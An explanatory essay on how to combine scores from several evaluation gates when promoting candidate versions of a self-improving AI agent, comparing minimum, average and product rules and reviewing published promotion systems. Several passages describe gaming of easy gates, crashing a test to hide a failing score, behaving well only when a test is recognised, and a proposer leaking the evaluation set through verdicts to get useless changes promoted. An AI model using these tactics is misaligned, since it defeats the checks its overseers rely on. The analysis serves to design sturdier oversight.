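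### What each error costs

The right balance depends on how much worse a false promotion is than a false rejection. Grabovsky and Wainer choose cut-scores that minimise the total of both errors, each weighted by its seriousness. We can use the same calculation to compare the minimum with the average in the example of 1,000 candidates.

With a threshold of 0.70, the minimum refuses 204 good candidates and promotes 8 bad ones. An equally weighted average at the same threshold refuses almost no good candidates but promotes 99 bad ones. If a false promotion is k times as bad as a false rejection, the total loss is 204 + 8k for the minimum and 99k for the average. The minimum therefore has the lower loss only when k is above about 2.2.

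The next table adds a different threshold for each rule. Costs are in units of one false rejection.

| Rule and threshold | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 0.70 | 99 | 198 | 495 | 1,980 |
| Average, 0.83 | 228 | 258 | 348 | 798 |
| Minimum, 0.70 | 212 | 220 | 244 | 364 |
| Minimum, 0.65 | 90 | 110 | 170 | 470 |

At k = 1 and k = 2, the average beats the minimum with the original threshold but loses to the minimum with a threshold of 0.65. The minimum therefore did poorly with the original threshold largely because that threshold did not allow for noise. Raising the average's threshold to 0.83 doesn't make the average competitive, because it then refuses 198 good candidates and still promotes 30 bad ones. The minimum with the original, higher threshold becomes the best of the four once a false promotion is weighted more than about 11 times as heavily as a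 false rejection.

The break-even point of 2.2 depends heavily on this example's assumptions. The following figures all compare the two rules at a threshold of 0.70.

| Change to the example | The minimum is cheaper if k is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| 10 gates instead of 5 | 3.9 |
| 20 gates instead of 5 | 6.0 |
| 10 bad candidates in 1,000 instead of 100 | 25 |
| Bad candidates score 0.65 on every gate | 16 |

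When bad candidates are rare, most of the candidates a veto could refuse are good. When bad candidates are slightly too weak on every gate, the average promotes only 13 of the 100, because it combines five small shortfalls into one clear result. The minimum does better when a bad candidate is strong on most gates and fails one badly, which is the pattern that gaming the easy gates produces.

k is hard to estimate, partly because the harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. A search that produces hundreds of similar candidates a day loses little when a gate refuses one, since another will soon replace it. But if the refused candidate was a rare improvement, the loss may be large. It may be larger still if the candidate would have fixed a security hole, because the faulty version stays in use.

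## Whether the scores can be compared at all

The calculations so far assume that a score means the same thing on every gate. This is most obvious for the minimum, which treats 0.6 on safety as worse than 0.7 on speed. A shared range from 0 to 1 does not make scores comparable. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) makes this point about ratings that all run from 0 to 100. Suppose the safety score is the share of attacks an agent resists, and the speed score falls linearly from 1 for an instant answer to 0 for one that takes 10 seconds. Nothing in these definitions makes resisting 60% of attacks worse than answering in 3 seconds.

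### How a change of scale changes the winner

Suppose agent A resists 62% of attacks and answers in 3 seconds, while agent B resists 75% and answers in 4.5 seconds. If the speed score falls to zero at 10 seconds, their speed scores are 0.70 and 0.55, so A has the higher minimum, 0.62 to 0.55. If it falls to zero at 20 seconds, their speed scores are 0.85 and 0.775, and B has the higher minimum, 0.75 to 0.62. The ranking changes even though the agents are the same and neither definition of speed is wrong.

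The next table shows how three rules respond to this and other changes. Each cell gives the winner, followed by the combined scores of A and B.

| Change of scale | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (0.62, 0.55) | A (0.66, 0.65) | A (0.43, 0.41) |
| Put the zero for speed at 20 seconds | B (0.62, 0.75) | B (0.74, 0.76) | B (0.53, 0.58) |
| Halve all safety scores | B (0.31, 0.38) | A (0.51, 0.46) | A (0.22, 0.21) |
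| Halve all speed scores | A (0.35, 0.28) | B (0.49, 0.51) | A (0.22, 0.21) |
| Take 0.2 off all safety scores | B (0.42, 0.55) | A (0.56, 0.55) | B (0.29, 0.30) |

Multiplying one gate's scores by a constant never changes the ranking by product, and adding a constant never changes the ranking by average. Either change can alter the ranking by minimum. Moving the zero for speed to 20 seconds makes both changes, because it halves each speed score and adds 0.5. A designer who uses the average can undo the effect on the ranking by doubling the weight on speed relative to safety, but a plain minimum has no weights to adjust.

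If one gate is scored on a harsh scale, its score can also determine every result. If a safety judge never gives more than 0.5, and every serious candidate scores above 0.5 on speed, the minimum is always the safety score. Speed then doesn't affect the ranking, and no candidate reaches a threshold of 0.70.

### What each rule needs to know

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individuals' preferences or welfare into a collective ranking, faces the same problem when comparing different people's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, ranking outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person requires comparing people's levels of welfare. Ranking them by total welfare requires comparing only people's gains and losses. Counting the people below some line requires only that the line be meaningful for each person separately.

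Comparing minimums, unlike comparing averages, requires only the order of the scores. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) considers scales on which only the order of the numbers has meaning, such as grades from bad to excellent. Scores of 3 and 5 have a lower average than scores of 1 and 8. Relabelling 3 as 4 and 5 as 7 keeps the grades in the same order but gives the first pair the higher average. The first pair has the higher minimum under both labellings. The minimum is therefore safe to use with such grades, as long as every gate uses the same ones.

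If each gate has its own ordinal scale, few rules for combining the scores give a stable ranking. Marichal and Mesiar report a proof that a continuous rule does so only if it follows a single criterion or ignores them all. When the criteria are people's well-being, Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call a rule that follows one person a dictatorship. A designer who wants to use several gates therefore has to supply information that links their scales.

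### Scores relative to other candidates

A common way to put gate scores on the same scale is to normalise them, which means rescaling each gate's scores using the scores of the candidates at hand. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) shows that the ranking can depend heavily on the normalisation method. Tofallis ranked six candidates on five criteria by a weighted sum, using four standard normalisations. One candidate came last under two of them and second under the other two.

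Removing weak candidates can also change the order of those that remain. In another of his examples, five candidates rank A, B, C, D, E after the program divides every score by the highest on that criterion. Removing D and E lowers the highest score on two criteria, and the same calculation then puts C first and A last.

Tofallis recommends multiplying scores instead, partly because judges differ in strictness. A judge who never gives more than 9 out of 10 is in effect using a different unit, and a change of unit doesn't alter a ranking by product. This works if the strict judge's scores are proportional to everyone else's. But a judge who subtracts a fixed amount from every score shifts the zero point, and the last row of the table shows that the product is then no safer than the minimum.

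The scale often makes little difference in practice. Tofallis multiplied the raw scores of 83 British business schools, and the resulting ranks differed from those in a published league table by less than one place on average. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on ten invented countries and found that rankings differed mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles. But gaming the easy gates also produces unbalanced profiles.

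Several training methods normalise scores within a small group of answers. *DARC* (2026) does so for each prompt because reward models differ in scale and offset. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), on ranking lists of items, rescales each objective so that the worst list in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then raises the zeros slightly, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

Scores rescaled within a group can show which candidate is better, but they are unsuitable for a promotion threshold. If three candidates resist 95%, 96% and 97% of attacks, rescaling gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, and taking the minimum across gates means rejecting the first over a trivial difference. In a group of very insecure candidates, the least insecure one still gets a 1.

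### When equal weights give unequal influence

Even a single judge can use different scales for different criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) measures this for judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to each criterion in a rubric. The score is the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No", so a confident judge gives a large positive or negative number. The reward gain of a criterion is the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. With equal weights, a criterion with three times the reward gain has three times the influence.

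Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10, and a response scores 0 on any criterion it fails. One response meets the second and third criteria and gets 20 points. Another meets only the first and gets 30, so the worse response wins.

The researchers split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

- the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain, which always favours the response that meets more criteria
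- the effect of unequal gains, which depends on which response meets the high-gain criteria
- the remaining variation, because the judge doesn't give the same score to every response that meets a criterion

With a small judge model, Mistral-7B, the raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the better response, but only 86.44% when they favoured the worse one. With a larger judge, the figures were 98.08% and 94.25%.

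The obvious remedy, equalizing the gains, made the rankings worse. The researchers used the true labels to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that responses failing the criterion averaged 0 and responses meeting it averaged 1. The share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. In the worst case, with the larger judge on other data, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

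Dividing by a small gain leaves more noise in a score than dividing by a large one. If scores on two criteria typically vary by 4 points around their average, dividing by a gain of 20 reduces this variation to 0.2, but dividing by a gain of 2 reduces it only to 2, so the criterion with the smaller gain adds ten times as much noise. A small gain may mean that the judge can hardly detect whether a response meets the criterion, in which case the criterion should have little influence.

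Clipping worked better. For each prompt, the researchers sorted all the scores into a low and a high cluster and used the median of each as a limit. They moved any score outside these limits to the nearer limit, so no criterion could contribute more than the distance between the two limits. In the example above, capping every score at 15 gives the better response 20 points and the worse one 15.

Clipping raised the two figures from 75.30% to 77.22% and from 36.99% to 42.12%. In the researchers' breakdown, it corrected 74 pairs but reversed 35 that had been right. In 58 of the corrected pairs, unequal gains had favoured the worse response. The benefit was larger in training, where a model that scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training scored 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped ones.

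Capping only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, almost as many as the 1,007 with both limits. This suggests that the main danger in a sum is one very high score, which is also what a gamed gate produces. The study did not test the minimum, for which a cap on high scores seldom matters. A low-gain criterion is a greater problem for the minimum. If a judge gives 0.6 to responses that meet a criterion and 0.5 to those that don't, even a very good response can't have a minimum much above 0.6.

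### Calibrating gates on known cases

Reward models trained on preferences have no fixed zero. They learn only from the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt fits the training data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if each model in an ensemble ends up with a different constant, the minimum across models is "meaningless". They fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pushes the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, did not need this penalty.

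For other gates, a designer can fix the scale with reference cases. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) shows that scores become comparable if each criterion has two reference levels that mean the same thing on every criterion. A designer might use candidates already known to be bad and known to be good. If these average b and g on a gate, a raw score x becomes

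s = (x − b)/(g − b).

If known bad candidates average 0.50 with a safety judge and known good ones average 0.80, rescaling turns a raw score of 0.62 into 0.40. But this is essentially the correction that made rankings worse in the rubric study, and it amplifies noise in the same way. Noise of 0.05 in the raw score becomes 0.17 on this gate, compared with 0.06 on a gate whose reference averages are 0.10 and 0.90. Under the minimum, the noisier gate will cause most of the false rejections. When good and bad cases score almost alike, the designer should improve the gate or run it several times before rescaling its scores.

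Developers can also give scores on different gates a common meaning by converting them to probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward model's output is not a probability and must be converted into one for safety gating. A developer could collect past candidates that scored about 0.9 on a gate and count how many were acceptable. If 60% were, 0.9 becomes 0.6. This takes many labelled cases for each gate. The conversion also becomes inaccurate when an optimiser learns to reach 0.9 by gaming, so the labelled cases should include gamed candidates.

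### Separate thresholds and weighted minimums

A separate threshold for each gate avoids most of these difficulties. The designer might require an agent to resist at least 60% of attacks and answer within 5 seconds. Agents A and B both pass, and they would still pass on a different scale as long as the thresholds were converted in the same way as the scores. The rule needs only one meaningful point on each scale.

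It does not determine which of the two agents is better. Ranking them by their smallest margin would again require comparing quantities with no common unit, since A's margins are 2 percentage points and 2 seconds. The designer can rank the passing candidates by their score on one chosen gate, or use a weighted score with deliberately chosen exchange rates between the units.

Designers who want some gates to count for less sometimes use a weighted minimum. One version, which appears in *Aggregation functions on n-dimensional ordered vectors equipped with an admissible order* (2021), multiplies each score by its weight and takes the lowest result. Lowering a gate's weight then gives it more power to block a candidate, not less. If security has a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0.5, a candidate that scores 0.8 for security and 0.9 for style gets weighted scores of 0.8 and 0.45, so style decides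 the result.

Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, describes a better version, due to Dubois and Prade:

min over all gates of max(ωᵢ, sᵢ).

Here gate i can lower the result no further than ωᵢ, so an essential gate gets an ωᵢ of 0 and an unimportant one gets a value near 1. The gamed candidate in the running example scores 0.10 on gate 4. It fails with a result of 0.50 when ω₄ is 0.50, but raising ω₄ to 0.75 raises the result to 0.75, and the candidate passes.

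In a yes-or-no decision at threshold t, this formula lets a gate block a candidate only if its ωᵢ is below t, and any such gate can do so on its own. Beyond that, the exact values of the ωᵢ affect only the ranking. The formula still requires the ωᵢ and the scores to be on a common scale.

### Missing scores

Sometimes a gate returns no score, perhaps because a test crashed or ran out of time. Leaving that gate out of an average has the same effect as giving it the average score of the other gates, while leaving it out of the minimum has the same effect as giving it a pass. Without gate 4, the gamed candidate has an average of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.98.

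Tofallis examined a league table that averaged whatever components were available for each school, whereas he dropped schools with missing components. Averaging this way is risky in a promotion program, because an agent may be able to crash a test it would fail and so keep the low score out of its average. da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn of a similar incentive in country rankings. Excluding countries that miss a threshold gives them a reason to miss it on purpose, whereas giving them the lowest score keeps them in the ranking.

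Counting a missing score as zero removes that incentive under the minimum. The judges in the rubric study had a similar instruction, to answer "No" if a response lacked support for a criterion. But counting a missing score as zero is not enough under an equally weighted average, which promotes the gamed candidate even with a zero on gate 4.

The meaning of zero also depends on the scale. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents partly on comparisons between their own attempts, and it gives an attempt an extra reward of zero when there is nothing to compare it with. The extra rewards are centred on zero, so this is neither a bonus nor a penalty. A program should therefore record a missing score as missing and decide separately how to treat it.

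The third option is to leave the decision open. The program can calculate the result twice, with the missing score at 0 and then at 1, and decide at once if both give the same verdict. If the honest candidate has no score on gate 3, its average lies between 0.57 and 0.82, so the program needs that score before it can apply a threshold of 0.70. Under the minimum, one failed gate is enough to reject a candidate whatever score is missing, but a candidate that passes every other gate always has to wait for the missing score.

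Waiting usually means running the gate again. Suppose ten gates each crash at random on 2% of runs. Under the minimum, counting every crash as a zero rejects 18% of good candidates, and allowing one rerun reduces this to 0.4%. If the same candidate crashes the same gate twice, the crashes are unlikely to be random, so the program can reasonably treat the missing score as a failure until someone has looked at the cause.

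## Using the same gates round after round

An agent that improves itself may send hundreds of candidates through the same gates. Over that many decisions, even a gate that rarely errs will promote some bad candidates, and the agent can adapt each new proposal to the earlier results. Researchers published several such systems in 2026. The four below leave the language model unchanged and edit its harness, the program around the model that holds its prompts, tools, memory and control logic.

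### How published systems decide

*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate desktop software. The system promotes an edit only if it passes all four gates. Two gates check the code, for example that the edit touches only permitted files and that the program still runs. The third compares average scores on two sets of 80 tasks, with three runs per task. Neither average may fall, and at least one must rise. The fourth tests a prediction that the model writing the edit must record before the evaluation, such as that the agent will close an open save dialog before it reports success. More of the tasks checked must support the prediction than contradict it.

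An edit must pass every gate, but within the score gate, success on one task can offset failure on another. Across six underlying models, 106 edits passed the code checks, and the system promoted 28 of them. When Yang and colleagues removed the prediction gate for one model, the system promoted 8 of 21 edits instead of 7 of 25, but the score on a sealed set of test tasks rose by 6.3 points instead of 10.2. They ran one search with each version, so chance may account for part of the difference.

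*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) also uses a conjunctive rule, but with a tolerance. The first gate rejects updates that take shortcuts, either by copying failed questions and their answers into the harness or by adding more than five worked examples to a file. The second gate requires accuracy to rise by at least δ on the current batch of 40 tasks and to fall by at most ε on each of the two previous batches. The experiments set δ to 0 and ε to 0.025, which is one task in 40. An update that leaves accuracy unchanged on the current batch and breaks one task in each earlier batch therefore passes the second gate.

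After each pass through the training tasks, the system limits the damage by keeping whichever accepted version does best on separate validation tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that the gates rejected "a substantial fraction" of updates. Final accuracy on one benchmark was 86.9% with the shortcut gate and 80.1% without it.

Gains can offset losses under the rule in *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). A language model scores each task against a checklist that it wrote before the run. Apart from an allowance for noise, the net gain must exceed the total loss, so the total gain on tasks that improved must be more than twice the total loss on tasks that got worse. An edit that raises five tasks by 10 points each can pass even if it lowers a sixth by almost 25.

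The rule is mixed because it also caps the number of tasks that may get worse. With a cap of zero, any noticeable loss is a veto. A higher cap doesn't limit how much a task may lose, so one crucial task could fall from 100 to 0 if the others gained enough.

Zhang and colleagues report that all 19 promotions were free of regressions in the tests that reran the tasks for each candidate. The rule guarantees that the average checklist score rises with every promotion, so their held-out results are better evidence. On four streams of changing tasks, the average held-out score never fell from one block of tasks to the next. On another benchmark, a critic model picked the best candidate and decided whether to promote it in a single judgment. It accepted all 24, so that result gives no evidence that the gate can reject a bad candidate.

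*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. Each repair goes through four gates in sequence: a code check, a trial run, the 50 questions that prompted the repair and 100 held-out questions. Of 44 repairs, the first gate rejected one and the third rejected 27. The held-out gate was meant to be the main safeguard, but it rejected only two of the 16 repairs that reached it, and the other 14 were promoted.

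These four systems apply vetoes between gates, or to the number of harmed tasks, and let tasks offset one another within a score. None of them takes the lowest of several graded scores.

### Passing by luck

An edit with no real effect passes GUI-HARVEST's score gate about one time in four, because each of the two averages is equally likely to land above or below the current version's by chance. The system allows five attempts to improve a given version. If all five edits are useless and the system compares them with the same recorded scores, at least one passes about 59% of the time. Useless edits are less likely to pass in later rounds, because part of the current version's recorded score is then due to luck, which makes it harder to beat. The prediction gate also helps, since an edit with a lucky score still has to change the agent's behaviour in the way its author predicted.

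The held-out gate in Regimes is easier to pass because a tie is enough. A useless repair that changes 12 of the 100 answers at random passes 61% of the time.

A small test can also rank candidates differently from a larger one. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes results whose order on 36 samples changed on 500. In another of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a rising reward is not enough reason to promote a checkpoint.

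Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three sources of false promotion:

- Selection within a round: the best-scoring of several candidates tends to have a lucky score.
- Repeated testing: more tests give more chances for at least one mistake.
- Adaptation: later candidates depend on how earlier ones did on the same evaluation set.

The first source makes one of GUARD's results harder to interpret. In one test, choosing the better of two candidates before the gate cut rejected rounds by 64% compared with proposing one at a time. The chosen candidates may have been better, but some may only have scored higher by luck, because the program uses the same scores to choose a candidate and to decide whether to promote it.

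Sun and colleagues measured false promotions in a loop that improved a program that classified forest cover types. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes, and the promotion rule evaluated them on the same 2,000 examples. The researchers then checked every promotion on 50,000 other examples and counted it as false if accuracy had not risen. They ran each rule 30 times, including their own, called REUSE.

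| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% significance test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Same test, with the 5% split over 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Almost a fifth of the promotions under the first rule were false, yet its final program was as good as the one from REUSE. False promotions did little harm here because a better version could soon replace a slightly worse one. They would matter more if a bad version could do lasting damage while in use.

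If all 1,600 candidates in a run had been exactly as good as the current version, the second rule would have passed about 80 by luck. It actually made only four false promotions in 30 runs, presumably because most changes to a working program make it clearly worse.

A larger evaluation set helped the cautious rules most. With 10,000 examples, the split test gained 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19. The rule that took the largest gain still made 71 false promotions.

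### What each verdict reveals

Even when the scores are hidden, each promotion decision gives the proposer a little information about the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues prove that a proposer can exploit this information even if it sees only past decisions.

The proposer can add features that have no real value but that, by chance, raise or lower the score on the particular tasks in the evaluation set. It pairs each feature with a small genuine improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the feature raises the score. Every promotion so far is genuine, but the proposer also learns from each one which feature raises the score. It then submits a candidate that adds all these features a second time, with no genuine improvement.

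Suppose each of these features raises the score by at least one standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. About one useless feature in six does this. When the proposer combines P of them, their gains add up to at least P standard errors, but the standard error of the total is only √P times as large. The final candidate therefore appears at least √P standard errors better than the current version. With 25 features, which take about 160 attempts to find, the apparent gain is at least 5 standard errors. A useless candidate chosen without knowledge of the evaluation set would do that well about once in 3.5 million attempts.

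A gate with a fixed threshold will therefore eventually make a false promotion. Sun and colleagues derive how fast the threshold must rise for gates that compare it with a standardised gain. Before the first promotion, the threshold for N attempts must be about √(2 ln N) standard errors, which is 2.1 for 10 attempts, 3.0 for 100 and 3.8 for 1,600. After P promotions, it must be about √(2P ln(N/P)), which is 7.6 for five promotions in 1,600 attempts. These figures are only rough because the proof concerns long runs.

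REUSE raises its threshold by counting every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current round. If there are K candidates in each round and p promotions before round t, the number of possible histories is C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion. For each history, the candidates are fixed without reference to the evaluation set, so an ordinary significance test is valid. REUSE divides the permitted error rate α among all these tests, and each comparison gets

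δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. However, small improvements become undetectable. If two versions give different results on a share d of n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d ln(2/δ)/n). The table shows this minimum gain in percentage points for eight candidates per round and versions whose results differ on 10% of tasks.

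| Round | Earlier promotions | 2,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

Promotions raise the bar much faster than failed rounds do, because each promotion could have gone to any of eight candidates in any earlier round. Since the bar keeps rising while real gains usually shrink as a system improves, a long run will eventually need new evaluation tasks.

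The guarantee holds only if the proposer learns nothing about the evaluation set except the decisions. Most loops reveal more. HarnessEvolve returns a rejected update with the reason for its rejection, and the optimiser may revise it up to three times. GUI-HARVEST records score changes in a log that guides later edits. Its six models gained an average of 8.2 points on the validation tasks, where the optimiser saw only average scores, and 5.4 on the sealed test tasks. For one model, the gain fell from 5.9 to 1.5. Leakage, lucky selection and differences between the tasks may each explain some of this gap.

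The worst case may also be rare. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows. The proposer in their proof sets out to exploit the gate, whereas an ordinary proposer may find the same kind of features only occasionally, by chance.

### Promotions without progress

Nakajima ran the Regimes loop on five different splits of the same question set. Four runs raised held-out accuracy by 0.05 to 0.10. The fifth made more promotions than any other run, six in all, but accuracy rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. One of the six changed how the agent ranked the chat messages it retrieved. The other five changed its prompt, with these results on the held-out questions:

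| Prompt change | Gain in accuracy | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.01 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | +0.07 | 9 | 2 |
| Third | +0.09 | 13 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifth | +0.01 | 7 | 6 |

Every change passed, because the gate required only that accuracy not fall. Nakajima estimates that noise alone shifts accuracy by 0.02 to 0.04, so three of the five results are indistinguishable from no change. This run also had the least room to improve, since the agent had failed only six of the 50 questions that guided the repairs.

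According to Nakajima, each row compares a change with the version just before it, and the gains did not accumulate because later changes reworked questions that earlier ones had fixed. The numbers fit this account poorly. A gain of 0.09 on a version that scores about 0.79 gives 0.88, yet the resulting version scored about 0.79 when it became the baseline for the next change. The last row is also identical to the result for the whole run, as it is in the most successful run. The match would be expected if each row measured the change from the original version. If so, the fourth change lowered accuracy by nine points, and the gate allowed it because accuracy was still no lower than at the start.

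On either reading, the gate needed a larger margin. Nakajima's code lets users require a gain of 0.02, which would have blocked three of the five prompt changes. Nakajima also proposes stopping the loop when gains level off. The gate could also compare each candidate with the best version so far as well as the current one.

Tolerances can cause a slower decline. Ganesan's program, described at the start, lets performance fall by up to 0.03 on each set of tasks. Ten promotions that each used the full tolerance would all pass, but together they would lower performance by 0.30. HarnessEvolve's performance gate has the same weakness for tasks older than its last two batches. A fixed minimum score for each gate prevents this because the limit does not drop when the version in use gets worse.

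### Candidates that depend on the verdict

Statistical corrections assume that a candidate has a definite quality for the gate to estimate. Moser and colleagues drop that assumption in their proof, described at the start, that every gate must sometimes err. The candidate in their proof does the opposite of what the gate's verdict implies.

They note that, for a fixed current version, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide such questions about the behaviour of every other program. They also prove a version for a task that seems easier, where a search procedure may read the proposer's code and only has to find one improvement, if the proposer offers any, instead of judging every candidate.

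Their proposer offers one new candidate and endless copies of the current version. The new candidate behaves badly if the search selects it and well otherwise, so selecting it is not an improvement. Neither is selecting a copy of the current version. If the search selects nothing, it has missed a real improvement, because the new candidate then behaves well.

Few real candidates contain a copy of their gate, but an agent that recognises a test and behaves well only during it has a similar effect. A designer can still avoid all false promotions by rejecting every candidate, so the theorem does not determine how to balance false promotions against false rejections.

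Limiting the tests and the number of proposals restores the guarantees only for the score on those tests. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers true quality. To illustrate, suppose every test lasts an hour, but the agent works for a full day in use. Each update could improve the agent's performance in the first hour and add a fault that appears only in the second. The gate would approve every update while the agent got steadily worse, and no statistical correction would help, because the gains in the first hour are real.

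### What a stricter aggregation rule changes

A veto helps most against candidates that would otherwise pass without a lucky scoring error. The gamed candidate in the running example passes the average rule on its first attempt. Under the minimum rule, it passes only in a round when gate 4 makes a very large error in its favor.

Repetition weakens the veto when a candidate only narrowly fails one requirement. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the bad ones had a true score of 0.57 on one gate and passed it 10% of the time. After 22 such candidates, there is a 90% chance that at least one has passed. The minimum already gives that gate a full veto, so the program needs a more precise gate. Averaging nine independent runs cuts the noise from 0.1 to 0.033 and the chance of a lucky pass from 10% to 0.005%. Even 1,000 such candidates would then have less than a 5% chance of producing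 a false promotion. However, rerunning the same tasks does not remove the luck in which tasks were chosen for the gate, so a precise gate also needs more tasks.

Vetoes do not prevent promotions without progress. *Regimes* already required a pass on every gate, and it failed because of the margin on one of them. Using the minimum also does not help against the chain of updates that raise the score and lower true quality. If every gate stops after an hour, all the scores, including the lowest, can rise together. A stricter rule is still subject to the impossibility result, and usually reduces false promotions only by increasing false rejections.

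The effect on leakage depends on what the program reports. A conjunctive rule can return a single yes or no for each candidate. If the program instead returns a separate yes or no for each of four gates, each reply has 16 possible values. Ten candidates then produce about a trillion possible reply histories instead of 1,024, and a correction like the one in REUSE would have to cover them all.

An agent still needs some detail to learn from its failures. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the proposer received feedback from 20,000 separate development examples, while REUSE returned only the promotion decision from the evaluation set. A program with several gates could similarly report every gate's full scores on the development tasks but only one joint decision from the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues prove their guarantee for a single score and leave safety and cost to future work.
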